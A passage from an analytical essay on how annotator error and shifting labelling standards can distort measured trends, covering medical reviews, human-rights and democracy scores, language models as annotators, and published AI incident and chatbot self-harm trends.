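Later work supports the direction of the adjustment. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) ran simulations based on published studies and found that a majority vote of three reviewers could overestimate preventable deaths by 50% to 100%, compared with a reliable measure such as 50 reviewers per case. They expect substantial overestimates whenever the true rate is below about 20% and reliability is low to moderate. Forster, O'Rourke and Shojania (2007), in *Combining ratings from multiple physician reviewers helped to overcome the uncertainty*, also found that a single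 reviewer tended to overestimate errors and that several reviewers were more accurate. In a later meta-analysis of eight studies, summarised by the patient safety site PSNet, 3.1% of 12,503 hospital deaths were judged preventable, which is between Hayward and Hofer's two figures.

But low agreement doesn't always inflate an estimate. Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, had four doctors rate each of 480 deaths from 0 to 100, then used a statistical model to sort the deaths into two groups. The model put 8.4% of deaths in a group the researchers called "possibly preventable". Individual doctors gave ratings above 50 to only 25% of the deaths in that group (the sensitivity) and to 0.6% of the others (a specificity of 99.4%).

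With those error rates, the equation gives an observed share of 2.7%, which matches the 51 of 1,920 ratings that were above 50. Individual doctors' ratings therefore gave a far lower count than the model. This fits Leape's argument, which Kobewka describes, that doctors miss errors because they are reluctant to criticise colleagues. However, Kobewka and colleagues stress that only a fraction of the "possibly preventable" deaths would really have been prevented, so 2.7% might be too high against a stricter reference label. The error rates are also uncertain, with a 95% interval for specificity of 54.6% to 99.7%.

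The low sensitivity makes a trend hard to detect, whichever reference label is right. If a hospital with these error rates halved its share of possibly preventable deaths from 8.4% to 4.2%, and one doctor reviewed each of 480 deaths a year, the number rated above 50 would fall from about 13 to about 8. A difference that small could easily arise by chance. Kobewka concludes that reviews of this kind can detect only large differences in the rate of preventable deaths.

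## Can a changing standard create a trend?

A small change in annotators' error rates can look the same as a doubling of a rare harm, so it matters whether labelling standards change over time. They could change because annotators widen a category once clear cases become rare, or because the people who run a database rewrite its definitions. When experienced annotators leave, their replacements may read the same rules differently. News stories and other source reports might also become more detailed, which would make similar events look worse.

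Most of the evidence comes from outside AI, especially from psychology and from political science, where researchers have scored countries on human rights and democracy for decades.

### When clear cases become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven experiments with Harvard students. In the first, students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, that ranged from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. At the start, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range. That share stayed the same for one group and fell in steps to 6% for the other. By the end, students in the second group were calling dots blue that they had earlier said were not.

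| Experiment | Students | What changed | Effect on the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Blue dots became rare | Widened |
| 2 | 39 | The same, but students knew it would happen | Widened |
| 3 | 91 | The same, but some students had instructions to be consistent, with or without a prize | Widened |
| 4 | 37 | Blue dots became rare gradually or suddenly | Widened |
| 5 | 22 | Blue dots became common | Narrowed |
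| 6 | 48 | Threatening faces became rare | Widened |
| 7 | 84 | Unethical research proposals became rare | Widened |

In the third experiment, the five most consistent students could each win $10. Levari and colleagues estimated that the effect was only about 30% smaller for students offered this prize than for those given no special instructions. Asking for consistency without offering a prize made the effect larger.

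The last experiment most resembles labelling harm. Students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals. Some proposals were ambiguous, such as giving people a plant that causes itching and telling them it relieves itching. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

*New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin* (Dolan, 2022) describes the same effect in a study where seeing a disproportionate number of thin bodies changed what women considered a normal weight. But many studies, mostly of people searching images for a target, found the opposite (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021). When targets are rare, people become more reluctant to say they have seen one and miss more of them. Annotators with a detailed rulebook may also be more consistent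 than the students, who worked in a single session without a written definition of "blue" or "unethical".

If AI annotators behave like Levari and colleagues' students, the recorded trend would usually be flatter than the real one, because annotators would widen the category as a harm declined and narrow it as the harm spread. But the effect could also create a trend where none exists. Suppose a database starts accepting many more trivial incidents while the number of severe ones stays the same. Severe cases then make up a smaller share of what annotators read, so annotators may start to label borderline cases as severe, which would raise the severe count.

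### From ten categories of harm to thirteen

A new rulebook can change the standard much faster. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, for example, added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know or believe) and child sexual exploitation and abuse to the original ten categories of harm in its AI Incident Tracker.

When analysts summarise an incident by its highest severity score in any category, adding categories can raise that score but never lower it, so the change can create a false upward trend. Suppose there are 100 incidents in each of two years, and annotators use ten categories in the first year and thirteen in the second. Each year, 20 incidents would score 3 or more in at least one of the original categories, and another ten would do so only in a new category, perhaps because a chatbot left someone badly distressed but caused no other harm. The share of incidents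 counted as severe rises from 20% to 30%, even though the harm is the same.

Adding categories also adds chances for mistakes. If annotators wrongly score a harmless incident 3 or higher in each category 1% of the time, and these mistakes are independent, the incident has a 9.6% chance of at least one such score with ten categories and 12.2% with thirteen.

The same change can make average severity fall. An incident with one score of 4 and nine scores of 1 has an average of 1.3. Adding three more scores of 1 lowers the average to 1.23. So a single revision could produce one chart in which AI harm appears to be getting worse and another in which it appears to be getting milder.

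Relabelling the old incidents under the new scheme removes this problem. According to its current description, MIT applies the thirteen categories to every incident in the AI Incident Database, which suggests that it has relabelled the old ones. If so, the change of categories doesn't distort a series taken entirely from the current version, but comparing an old published figure with a new one would still be a mistake. Even figures for the original ten categories could differ, because MIT spot-checks for misclassifications and keeps revising the software.

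Relabelling can't add facts that the original reports left out. A journalist who covered a wrongful arrest in 2018 may never have asked how it affected the person's mental health, so the incident could score 1 for psychological harm however carefully someone relabels it. Human rights researchers have disagreed about a similar problem for more than a decade.

### Did governments stop improving?

Every year, the US State Department and Amnesty International publish reports on how governments treat people, and academic teams use them to score each country. One project, the Political Terror Scale, gives a score from 1 (good conditions) to 5 (pervasive abuse). Another, CIRI, scores torture, political imprisonment, killings and disappearances separately. According to these scores, governments' treatment of people barely improved worldwide between the late 1970s and 2010, even though democracy spread.

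Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argued that the scores failed to show an improvement because monitors had become stricter. They looked harder for abuse, looked in more places and classified more acts as abuse. In a 1999 case, for instance, the European Court of Human Rights said that acts it had once classified as "inhuman and degrading treatment" might count as torture in future.

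Reports on Guatemala show how much the raw material changed:

| Report year | Words on torture | CIRI score for torture |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 329 | 0 (frequent) |
| 1991 | 562 | 1 (some) |
| 2001 | 3,669 | 0 (frequent) |

The scores cannot show whether torture became more common in Guatemala after 1991 or the State Department just knew and wrote more about it. A later study by Park, Greene and Colaresi of the department's reports supports the general point. As Political Science Now's *How do new technologies make tracking human rights over time more complicated?* explains, new information can let monitors describe an abuse in finer detail even if the abuse hasn't got worse.

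To separate stricter monitoring from worse behaviour, Fariss built a statistical model in which each country has a hidden level of respect for human rights, θ. For a scale such as CIRI's, where a low score means more abuse, the model can be written as:

chance of a score of k or lower = F(αₖ − βθ)

F is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and β measures how closely the score follows θ. The threshold αₖ is the standard. If it rises, a country that behaves as before is more likely to get a bad score. Earlier models assumed the thresholds never changed. Fariss let them vary from year to year for the eight measures that are based on annual reports.

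But if θ rises by 1 in every country and the thresholds αₖ rise by β in the same year, αₖ − βθ doesn't change and neither do the expected scores. The scores therefore can't be used to tell whether governments improved while monitors became stricter, or nothing changed.

To get a fixed standard, Fariss used five records of whether a government had carried out mass killings or political executions in a given year. These events are easier to identify than torture, and researchers update the records when new evidence appears, whereas nobody revises old annual reports. Fariss held the thresholds for these records constant, and the model's estimates showed that respect for human rights had improved since the late 1970s.

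Allowing for changing standards also changed a well-known result about the UN Convention Against Torture. Countries that had ratified the treaty appeared to treat people worse than similar countries that hadn't when standards were assumed to be constant, but better when standards were allowed to change. The evidence for better treatment was weak (p < 0.098).

### Did the model find progress or assume it?

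Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, replaced all the scores for lesser abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers, reran Fariss's model, and got an identical improving trend. When they relaxed Fariss's assumptions so that every measure could have a similar influence on the result, the improvement disappeared.

The trend must therefore have come from the records of mass killing, which became less common over the period. In *Online Appendix for Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, Cingranelli and Filippov also projected the model to 2050 and found that respect for human rights would keep improving as long as mass killings stayed below their Cold War level, almost regardless of what happened to torture.

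This doesn't show that Fariss was wrong. Once the thresholds for the annual reports can move freely, the overall trend must come from whatever is held fixed, so replacing the report scores with random numbers should make little difference. But the test does show how much the trend depends on the assumption that mass killing and lesser abuses rise and fall together. If governments stopped massacring their opponents and began torturing them instead, torture scores would get worse, but the model would attribute this to stricter monitoring because the killing records had improved.

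Fariss's model fits the data better than one with constant standards, but the better fit shows only that the killing records and the report scores diverged over time, which would happen under either explanation. Fariss defended the finding in a 2019 reply. There is strong evidence that reports became longer and definitions broader, so flat scores probably hide some progress, but how much is still unclear.

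### Who changed, the monitors or the coders?

Fariss assumed that the academics who turn reports into scores ("coders") had kept the same standard. Arnon, Haschke and Park (2022) tested this in *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*. In 2016 they gave the Political Terror Scale's coders about 200 State Department reports from 2005, mixed with about 200 from 2015. They removed dates and other clues, and three coders read each report. More than two-thirds of the 2005 reports got the same score as they had in 2006. Of the rest, 38 got a lower score (better conditions) and 21 got a higher one.

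Arnon and colleagues found no significant change, but their test treated the two sets of scores as if they came from unrelated reports, which makes a small shift hard to detect. A sign test gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 38–21 if changes in both directions were equally likely. Coders may therefore have become slightly more lenient, the opposite of what would explain harsher scores.

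Arnon and colleagues also trained 29 text classifiers on reports from different ten-year periods and used each to predict the scores for 2012 to 2016. Classifiers trained on early reports were less accurate and predicted milder scores than the coders gave. Since the coders seemed stable, they concluded that the reports must have changed.

That conclusion is plausible but goes a little further than the evidence. If an early classifier gives milder scores to the same text, coders could have become harsher. The experiment rules this out only between 2006 and 2016, so they might have changed in the 1980s or 1990s. The early classifiers might also have missed abuses described in terms absent from their training data. The two studies also reached different conclusions about where the standard changed. Fariss found no change for political imprisonment, while Arnon and colleagues found changes for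 imprisonment and torture but hardly any for killings and disappearances.

The experiment is still a useful model for AI databases. It compares old and new labels for the same documents, so any difference must come from the annotators or their circumstances.

### Is democracy declining, or are experts more pessimistic?

A changing standard may have created an apparent decline in democracy, whereas in the human rights dispute it may have hidden an improvement. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) asks experts to judge matters such as whether a country's elections were free and fair. Its average score fell modestly over the decade to 2021, as did that of another index, Freedom House.

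In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng looked for the same decline in measures that need less judgement and mostly didn't find it. Ruling parties have lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached a term limit tried to evade it in 60 of 234 cases, with no clear trend. Governments jailed more journalists, but murders of journalists fell after about 2008.

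Little and Meng suggest that growing media coverage of democratic decline may have made experts harsher. Their argument comes down to an equation:

change in average score = real change + change in the experts' shared bias

V-Dem usually has five to ten experts for each question about a country, and it adjusts for the fact that some are harsher than others. But the adjustment assumes each expert's standard stays the same over time. If the experts all become harsher together, they will agree as much as before, so checking their agreement every year wouldn't reveal the shift.

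V-Dem's researchers replied that the answer depends on what democracy means. A government that takes over television stations and intimidates judges may still hold elections it could lose. Little and Meng accept that leaders may have switched to subtler methods that their measures miss, but they think anyone who claims this should provide evidence. Their result also depends on how countries are weighted. When countries are weighted by population, their index falls from about 2018, largely because of India and China.

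In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues looked for signs of bias in 19 waves of surveys about US democracy. They compared experts with the public, and also compared experts by whether they had coded for V-Dem or were vocal on Twitter. They found no sign of the bias that Little and Meng proposed, but acknowledged that this was not a direct test. Comparing experts with each other can reveal whether the most outspoken are unusually gloomy, but it would miss a shift in which all of them, along with the public, became gloomier because they follow the same news.

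In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, their reply to critics, Little and Meng say they wanted to start a debate rather than settle how global democracy had changed. That seems the right level of confidence, since they have shown only that expert bias could explain the decline.

### What can labels alone show?

Some comparisons remain valid when the standard changes. Fariss considers the annual human rights reports quite useful for comparing countries in the same year, because the same expectations apply to all of them. Chatbots that one group of annotators judges together can be compared for the same reason.

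Comparing how fast two types of harm are growing is riskier. The comparison works if annotators became stricter about both to the same degree, but in human rights data the standard seems to have moved more for some abuses than for others. Annotators of AI incidents could easily have become more alert to psychological harm from chatbots without changing how they judge car crashes.

To estimate the overall trend in a harm, researchers need information from outside the labels. AI incident data include a few possible equivalents of Fariss's killing records, such as deaths, arrests and financial losses. The standards for recording these are fairly stable, though someone still has to decide whether an AI system was responsible. They also have the weakness that Cingranelli and Filippov found in Fariss's model, because researchers can't infer anything about deepfake abuse from a fall in deaths from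 self-driving cars.

Researchers can't check labels of biased or insulting replies against death certificates or court records, but they can ask current annotators to label old items again. This works best for model outputs, because the text of an old reply hasn't changed since it was first labelled. For incidents, relabelling shows whether annotators have changed but not whether reporting has, because an annotator rereading a thin news story from 2018 has no more detail than the first annotator had.

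## Do language models as annotators solve the problem?

Relabelling a whole archive by hand is rarely practical, but a language model can do it every time the rules change. Models already do most of the labelling for the OECD's monitor and MIT's tracker. Studies by MIT and by Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested models against human reviewers. In both, the best models agreed with the reviewers' consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other.

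### How did the models score?

MIT compared eight models' labels for ten incidents with the consensus labels of its two reviewers. On severity, several models agreed with the consensus more closely than the reviewers had agreed with each other (a weighted kappa of 0.31), most clearly Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5. On risk tiers under the EU AI Act, four of the eight models agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. Gemma 3 27B was among them, so a model that does well on one kind of label can do badly on another.

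MIT then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially where they disagreed with the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human figure on every set of labels in the study.

In the scheming study, nine models scored the same 52 posts as the reviewers. Opus 4.6 did best, with a weighted kappa of 0.77 against the consensus, compared with 0.70 between the two reviewers. None of the other eight models exceeded 0.70, and one scored no higher than 0.40.

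### Does that make them as good as humans?

Both studies compare a model's agreement with a consensus to the agreement between two individuals. A consensus is easier to match, because some of the individuals' errors cancel out. Suppose that each reviewer's score is the true score plus a random error, and that the errors are independent and typically the same size. If two reviewers have a weighted kappa of κ, a third who is exactly as good should agree with their average at:

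4κ ÷ (3 + κ)

Each of the original two would do much better, at 2(1 + κ) ÷ (3 + κ), because their own score makes up half of the average.

| Weighted kappa | Scheming | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers with each other | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| An equally good third reviewer with their average | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Either of the two reviewers with their average | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Opus 4.6's score of 0.77 is therefore about what a third reviewer of the same quality would get. This is a good result, but it doesn't show that the model is better than the reviewers, and the score may be slightly too high because Opus 4.6 was the best of nine models on only 52 posts. For severity, a model that scores just above 0.31 would still do worse than a human reviewer. The table's estimate of 0.37 for an equally good reviewer is rough, because MIT's reviewers discussed their differences instead of averaging them.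 If the discussion removed all their errors, that reviewer would get about 0.47.

Even a model that met this higher standard would only have matched people who often disagreed about severity. Low human agreement also makes models look better than they are. If two people disagree about a yes-or-no label, any third label must match one of them, even a random one. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Across all items, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70 between people and 0.72 between Claude 3 Sonnet and the people's majority label. On the 58% of items where all the people agreed, the model's alpha with them was only 0.83.

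This comparison is slightly biased against the model. The human annotators agree perfectly on those items only because Elangovan and colleagues selected items with perfect agreement, and another person might have disagreed.

MIT's success with the EU AI Act labels is weaker evidence, because it wrote the clarifications after seeing the models' mistakes on the same ten incidents that it used for the final score. It also tried six revised prompts. A prompt that gives the right label 60% of the time has a 17% chance of getting at least eight of ten incidents right. With six such prompts, the chance that at least one does so is 67% if their results are independent. Similar prompts tend to get the same incidents right and wrong, so choosing the best of them would inflate the score less than this. MIT plans to run a larger study and to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for checking future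 versions.

### Is a consistent model a correct one?

MIT also ran each model three times on every incident to see how often it repeated its labels. Averaged over the five sets of labels, the rate ranged from 69% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Opus 4.6. Haiku 4.5 was still among the best at matching the consensus on severity. In the scheming study, the weighted kappa between runs of the same model ranged from 0.81 to 0.98.

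A model can repeat the same mistake every time. In Elangovan and colleagues' test, Claude 3 Sonnet's alpha was 0.96 with itself and 0.72 with the human majority.

Consistency is still useful for measuring trends. If a model's labels vary between runs, rerunning it on the same archive could produce a slightly different chart. High self-consistency makes this unlikely, but the chart could still be wrong.

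### What do fairer tests find?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a fairer test, which judges the model and a human by the same standard. It leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model or that human better matches the rest. The model passes if it does about as well as at least half of the humans, with a small allowance for costing less. The test needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items. MIT had only two reviewers, as did Shaffer Shane and colleagues, so neither could have used it.

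*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that works when different people label different items. This version replaces one of three human labels for each item with the model's label and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. When 18 models were tested on 20 datasets, they passed in 35% of the combinations. The pass rate rose to 47% when each model used its best prompt for each dataset, but choosing prompts after seeing the results inflates the figure, as it may have done for MIT.

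The results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed the test on restaurant reviews, but none passed it on hate speech. On DICES, Google's dataset of chatbot safety labels, human agreement was already low (alpha 0.20), and replacing one person with a model lowered it further for ten of the 11 models. The test measures only whether a model's labels are consistent with those of the people it would replace, so some of those models may have been closer to Google's safety experts than to ordinary annotators.

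*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) provides the best case for models. Its three authors and 13 models labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In the seven studies where the humans agreed most, their average alpha with each other was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an average alpha with them between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the humans' average was only 0.28, and the same models averaged 0.29 to 0.44 with them.

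Nakamura and colleagues also checked how often the models matched the third human on texts where the other two agreed. In the studies with higher agreement, the models matched the third human 89% of the time, and the published agreement rates imply that the other two humans did so about 92% of the time. In the other studies, the figure was about 81% for both models and humans. So models were nearly as good as another person on clear cases.

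But disagreement between models was about three times as high on texts that divided the humans. In one study, rewriting the definitions raised agreement between the humans from 0.27 to 0.64 and helped most of the recent models too. If a definition is vague, a single model can apply it to a thousand incidents without any disagreement to reveal the problem.

The human coders had no training or practice, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. The texts were also about subjects such as taxes and gun control, not AI harm. Models can replace a human annotator for some labels, but the studies so far don't show that they can do so for harm severity. A test with three or more reviewers and about 100 incidents would be much more informative than MIT's pilot.

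### The advantage of a fixed standard

A language model can measure a trend better than human annotators even if it is no more accurate, because researchers can apply the same model and prompt to incidents from every year, while human annotators change over time. If the model's error rates are also stable, the measured share of a harm will usually move in the same direction as the true share.

This could help a tracker whose labels are far from perfect. Mylius estimated from spot checks that the original version of MIT's tracker gave about 20% of incidents a severity score one or two points away from a human's. Errors were more common in categories that depend on how reports describe an event than in categories based on quantities. The software also stored a short justification for each label, which makes it easier to see why a group of labels is wrong and then relabel the whole archive.

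Even if researchers use the same model, its error rate may change over time. Arnon and colleagues trained classifiers on early human rights reports, and these scored later reports more mildly than human coders did. A language model could similarly misjudge new kinds of AI product, so researchers still need to check its error rates in each period.

### What happens when the model or prompt changes?

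The advantage of a fixed standard disappears if the model changes partway through a series. Mylius's original software used "the latest version of Claude Sonnet", so a new release could have changed the annotator without anyone on the tracker choosing to. Unless someone relabels the older incidents with the new model, differences between years on a chart that spans the change could come from the annotator as well as the incidents.

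Switching to a better model partway through a dataset can distort a trend as much as switching to a worse one. In the earlier discrimination example, raising specificity from 0.97 to 0.985 hid a doubling of the true share. Counts that use a severity cut-off are especially sensitive to a change of model. Nearly three-quarters of the scheming incidents only just reached the cut-off. If Shaffer Shane and colleagues had switched halfway through to a model that scored a quarter of these borderline incidents one point lower, the later months would have lost about 18% of their incidents. They avoided this problem by scoring all the posts with Opus 4.6.

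MIT plans to relabel its whole archive with an updated model and prompts, which would also avoid a break in the series. This is harder for a company that measures harmful replies every month, because it can relabel old conversations only if it has kept them. The company could instead keep using the old model, but developers eventually withdraw models that customers can't download. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends recording the model version and the exact prompt, which at least lets readers see where a series might break.

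A model's labels can also depend on how the prompt is worded. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that prompts with the same meaning produced noticeably different labels on tasks that required interpretation.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion. They used 18 models and several prompts per model to label texts for 37 social science tasks, including hate speech detection. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, first with the reference labels and then with the models' labels. A claim that discrimination makes up a larger share of incidents this year than last year has the same form, with years as the groups.

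GPT-4o had the lowest overall risk of error. Its labels still produced a significant difference in 26% of cases where the reference labels showed none. Where the reference labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. With both kinds of case weighted equally, the risk of a wrong conclusion was 31%.

Random labels produced a false difference in only about 8% of cases. GPT-4o's higher rate suggests that its labeling errors were more common in some groups of texts than in others, and uneven errors like these can create a false trend. Some of the wrong conclusions were less serious than they sound, because a tiny change in the labels can move a borderline result across the threshold for significance. But Baumann and colleagues found many wrong conclusions even when the result was not borderline.

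These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, since more capable models led to fewer wrong conclusions. But in one task, even a model and prompt with a high accuracy score (a weighted F1 of 0.93) led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

Researchers can also choose a model and prompt that give the answer they want. Baumann and colleagues found that for 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination they tried would have produced a statistically significant difference. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination would have reversed it. A trend is therefore more convincing if it appears with several reasonable models and prompts, but it may still not be real, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

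### Why not average several models?

A majority vote would remove most of the models' mistakes if those mistakes were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven companies. Like Elangovan and colleagues, Kohli had models judge whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority opinion of 100 people as the reference label. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula used earlier for MIT's severity ratings, the nine models were therefore equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones, and a thousand models with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6.

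The nine models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their mistakes had been independent. Methods that gave more weight to better models barely helped. Kohli estimates that ten people were worth four to six independent annotators, although the reference labels came from the same pool of people, which may favour the human annotators.

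Other tests also found limits to combining models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten models were worth 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families or prompt styles didn't remove the shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also averaged pairs of models on their scheming posts, and no pair did better than Opus 4.6 alone.

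Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

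Shared errors could also create a false trend in the safety of chatbots. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and so overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. A model that labels harmful replies could have a similar weakness. If a company's new chatbot shares more of the labelling model's mistakes about what is harmful than the old one did, its measured rate of harmful replies could fall even if its replies are just as harmful.

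## Which published AI harm trends survive these tests?

One way to test a published trend is to assume that the true harm did not change, then calculate how far the labels would have had to shift to produce the reported figures. If a tiny shift is enough, the labels from both periods need checking before anyone relies on the trend. If the shift would have to be very large, labelling error probably doesn't explain the trend, although more reporting or more use of AI still could.

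By this test, the AI Index's count of incidents is the most secure of four published claims. An estimate of how chatbots respond to people considering self-harm ranks second, and a reported rise in AI scheming ranks third. The claim that toxic content has become more severe is the weakest.

### Incidents rose from 233 to 362

Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly report on AI, takes its incident count from the AI Incident Database. It reports 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. A gap this large would almost never arise by chance if incidents had occurred independently and at the same rate in both years.

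Editors' decisions about whether to accept an event as an AI incident, and whether to give it one entry or several, can change this total. Disagreement about harm type or severity hardly affects it, as with any total count. The editors' decisions could explain the whole rise only if they would have rejected or merged 129 of the 362 entries for 2025 (36%) a year earlier.

There seems to be no published agreement coefficient for the editors' decisions, but in a small test of a similar judgement, Mengesha and colleagues asked people whether entries in the database matched a precise description, such as injuries or damage involving self-driving cars. The average kappa between two people was 0.56 for self-driving cars and 0.68 for chatbots. People agreed more about whether the harm had occurred (0.80 and 0.87) than about whether the entry concerned the right subject (0.67 and 0.51).

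So inclusion decisions take considerable judgment. But disagreement alone wouldn't add 129 entries, because some editors would be stricter than average and others more lenient. To produce that increase, the editors as a group would have had to become much more lenient within a year. That seems unlikely, especially since an earlier version of the editors' guide already covered alleged harms and near harms.

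Changes in reporting could explain the rise much more easily. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and pass it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition. The share of harms that reach the database is the product of the shares that pass each step. If each step let through just a 7.6% larger share than the year before, the number of entries would rise by 55% with no change in harm.

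The database also depends on a small number of people to find reports. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named contributors had made 84% of its 5,866 submissions. Most submit articles they happen to read, but some use keyword alerts, language models and machine translation to look for more. If a few busy contributors started using these tools in 2025, the count could have risen noticeably.

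The series is also hard to extend because editors can add incidents to the database months or years after they happen. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026. That is about 49 a month, compared with an average of 30 a month in the AI Index's figure for 2025, but some of the 148 may have happened before May. For the same reason, a fresh count for 2024 would probably be higher than 233, and comparing it with an early count for 2025 would be misleading.

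The rise is also weak evidence that AI has become more dangerous to use. According to figures collected by Mengesha and colleagues, ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. If growth was steady within each year, the average number of users in 2025 was about 2.6 times the 2024 average, a far larger increase than that in incidents. This comparison is crude because many incidents involve other kinds of AI, but it doesn't support the idea that harm per use went up.

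### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues designed a framework to separate harm from use. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what gives the harm an opportunity to occur, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For chatbots and self-harm, they asked about conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harmful event is a chatbot encouraging such thoughts or failing to discourage them, and the period is a calendar year.

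The analyst then estimates the number of harmful events and the number of opportunities, which the framework calls exposure, in two periods. Direct measurements are best, followed by combinations of partial sources and then expert judgement. If the experts can't agree, or their plausible range covers more than two orders of magnitude, the analyst should abstain. Otherwise, the two trends lead to one of four verdicts:

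| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

Estimated harmful replies rose by a factor of about 1.7, from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while conversations of this kind tripled to 12 million. The verdict was "mitigating" because harmful replies grew more slowly than conversations. Mengesha and colleagues stress that this verdict is possible even when total harm is large and growing.

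They gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. These weights come from simulations that assume each harm figure is very likely to be within a factor of two of the truth and each exposure figure within a factor of 1.5. Under those assumptions, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of simulations, rises in about 14% and barely changes in the rest. The difference between 82% and 14%, about 68%, is the total weight given to the two definite verdicts, and it is split between "mitigating" and "escalating" in proportion to their shares of the simulations. The 58.6% is therefore a deliberately cautious score, lower than the 82% probability that harm per conversation fell under the same assumptions.

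The simulation may even be too cautious, because it treats errors in harm and exposure as independent. Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying each month's conversations by the share of replies that were undesired, so an error in the number of conversations affects both harm and exposure and mostly cancels out when one is divided by the other. If the only uncertainty is a factor of 1.5 in each year's share of undesired replies, the same method gives "mitigating" a weight of about 94%.

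The conclusion then depends almost entirely on how OpenAI labels replies as desired or undesired. If the true share of undesired replies had stayed at 60% instead of falling to about a third, about 7.2 million conversations in 2025 would have had undesired replies. The labels would have missed 3.2 million of them (44%) after missing none the year before, and such a large change in the error rate is unlikely.

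A smaller error could still have exaggerated the improvement. Mengesha and colleagues' estimates imply that undesired replies fell by 87%, from 60% in the first half of 2025 to 8% at the end of the year. OpenAI's clinicians found a fall of only 39% to 52% between GPT-4o and the new version of GPT-5.

Mengesha and colleagues also had to assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT, whose share of use fell to around 60% over the two years. The table shows how much the result changes under less favourable assumptions. Its figures are based on a 60% share for ChatGPT and steady growth in users, which puts about 44% of the year's conversations before August.

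| Assumption about replies from August 2025 | Undesired replies in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Mengesha and colleagues' estimates are right | 33% |
| Other companies' chatbots didn't improve | 44% |
| Replies improved only as much as OpenAI's clinicians found | 43–47% |
| Both of these problems | 50–52% |

All four results are below the 60% for 2024, so the direction of the trend survives. But the improvement in the last row is small enough that a modest change in labelling could explain it.

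The rise in total harm is less certain than the fall in harm per conversation. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that 0.15% of weekly users had such conversations in both years, although OpenAI reported that figure only in October 2025. If the true share was 0.25% in 2024, there were about 4 million harmful replies in both years, and the total didn't rise. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change figures for such rare events.

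Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium and point out other gaps. Some users have several such conversations in a week, and long conversations can be counted more than once. OpenAI published some of its results only as graphs or relative changes. The estimate also doesn't separate teenagers, who are involved in most high-profile suicide cases, or companion apps that tend to agree with their users.

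### How two reports multiplied a count by thousands

Mengesha and colleagues also used the AI Incident Database to estimate the minimum number of harmful events, which rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

Nearly all of this came from composite reports, which describe many cases at once. The two entries for 2024 were individual suicides. The 12 entries for 2025 included six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and three safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful replies. The other three were composite reports:

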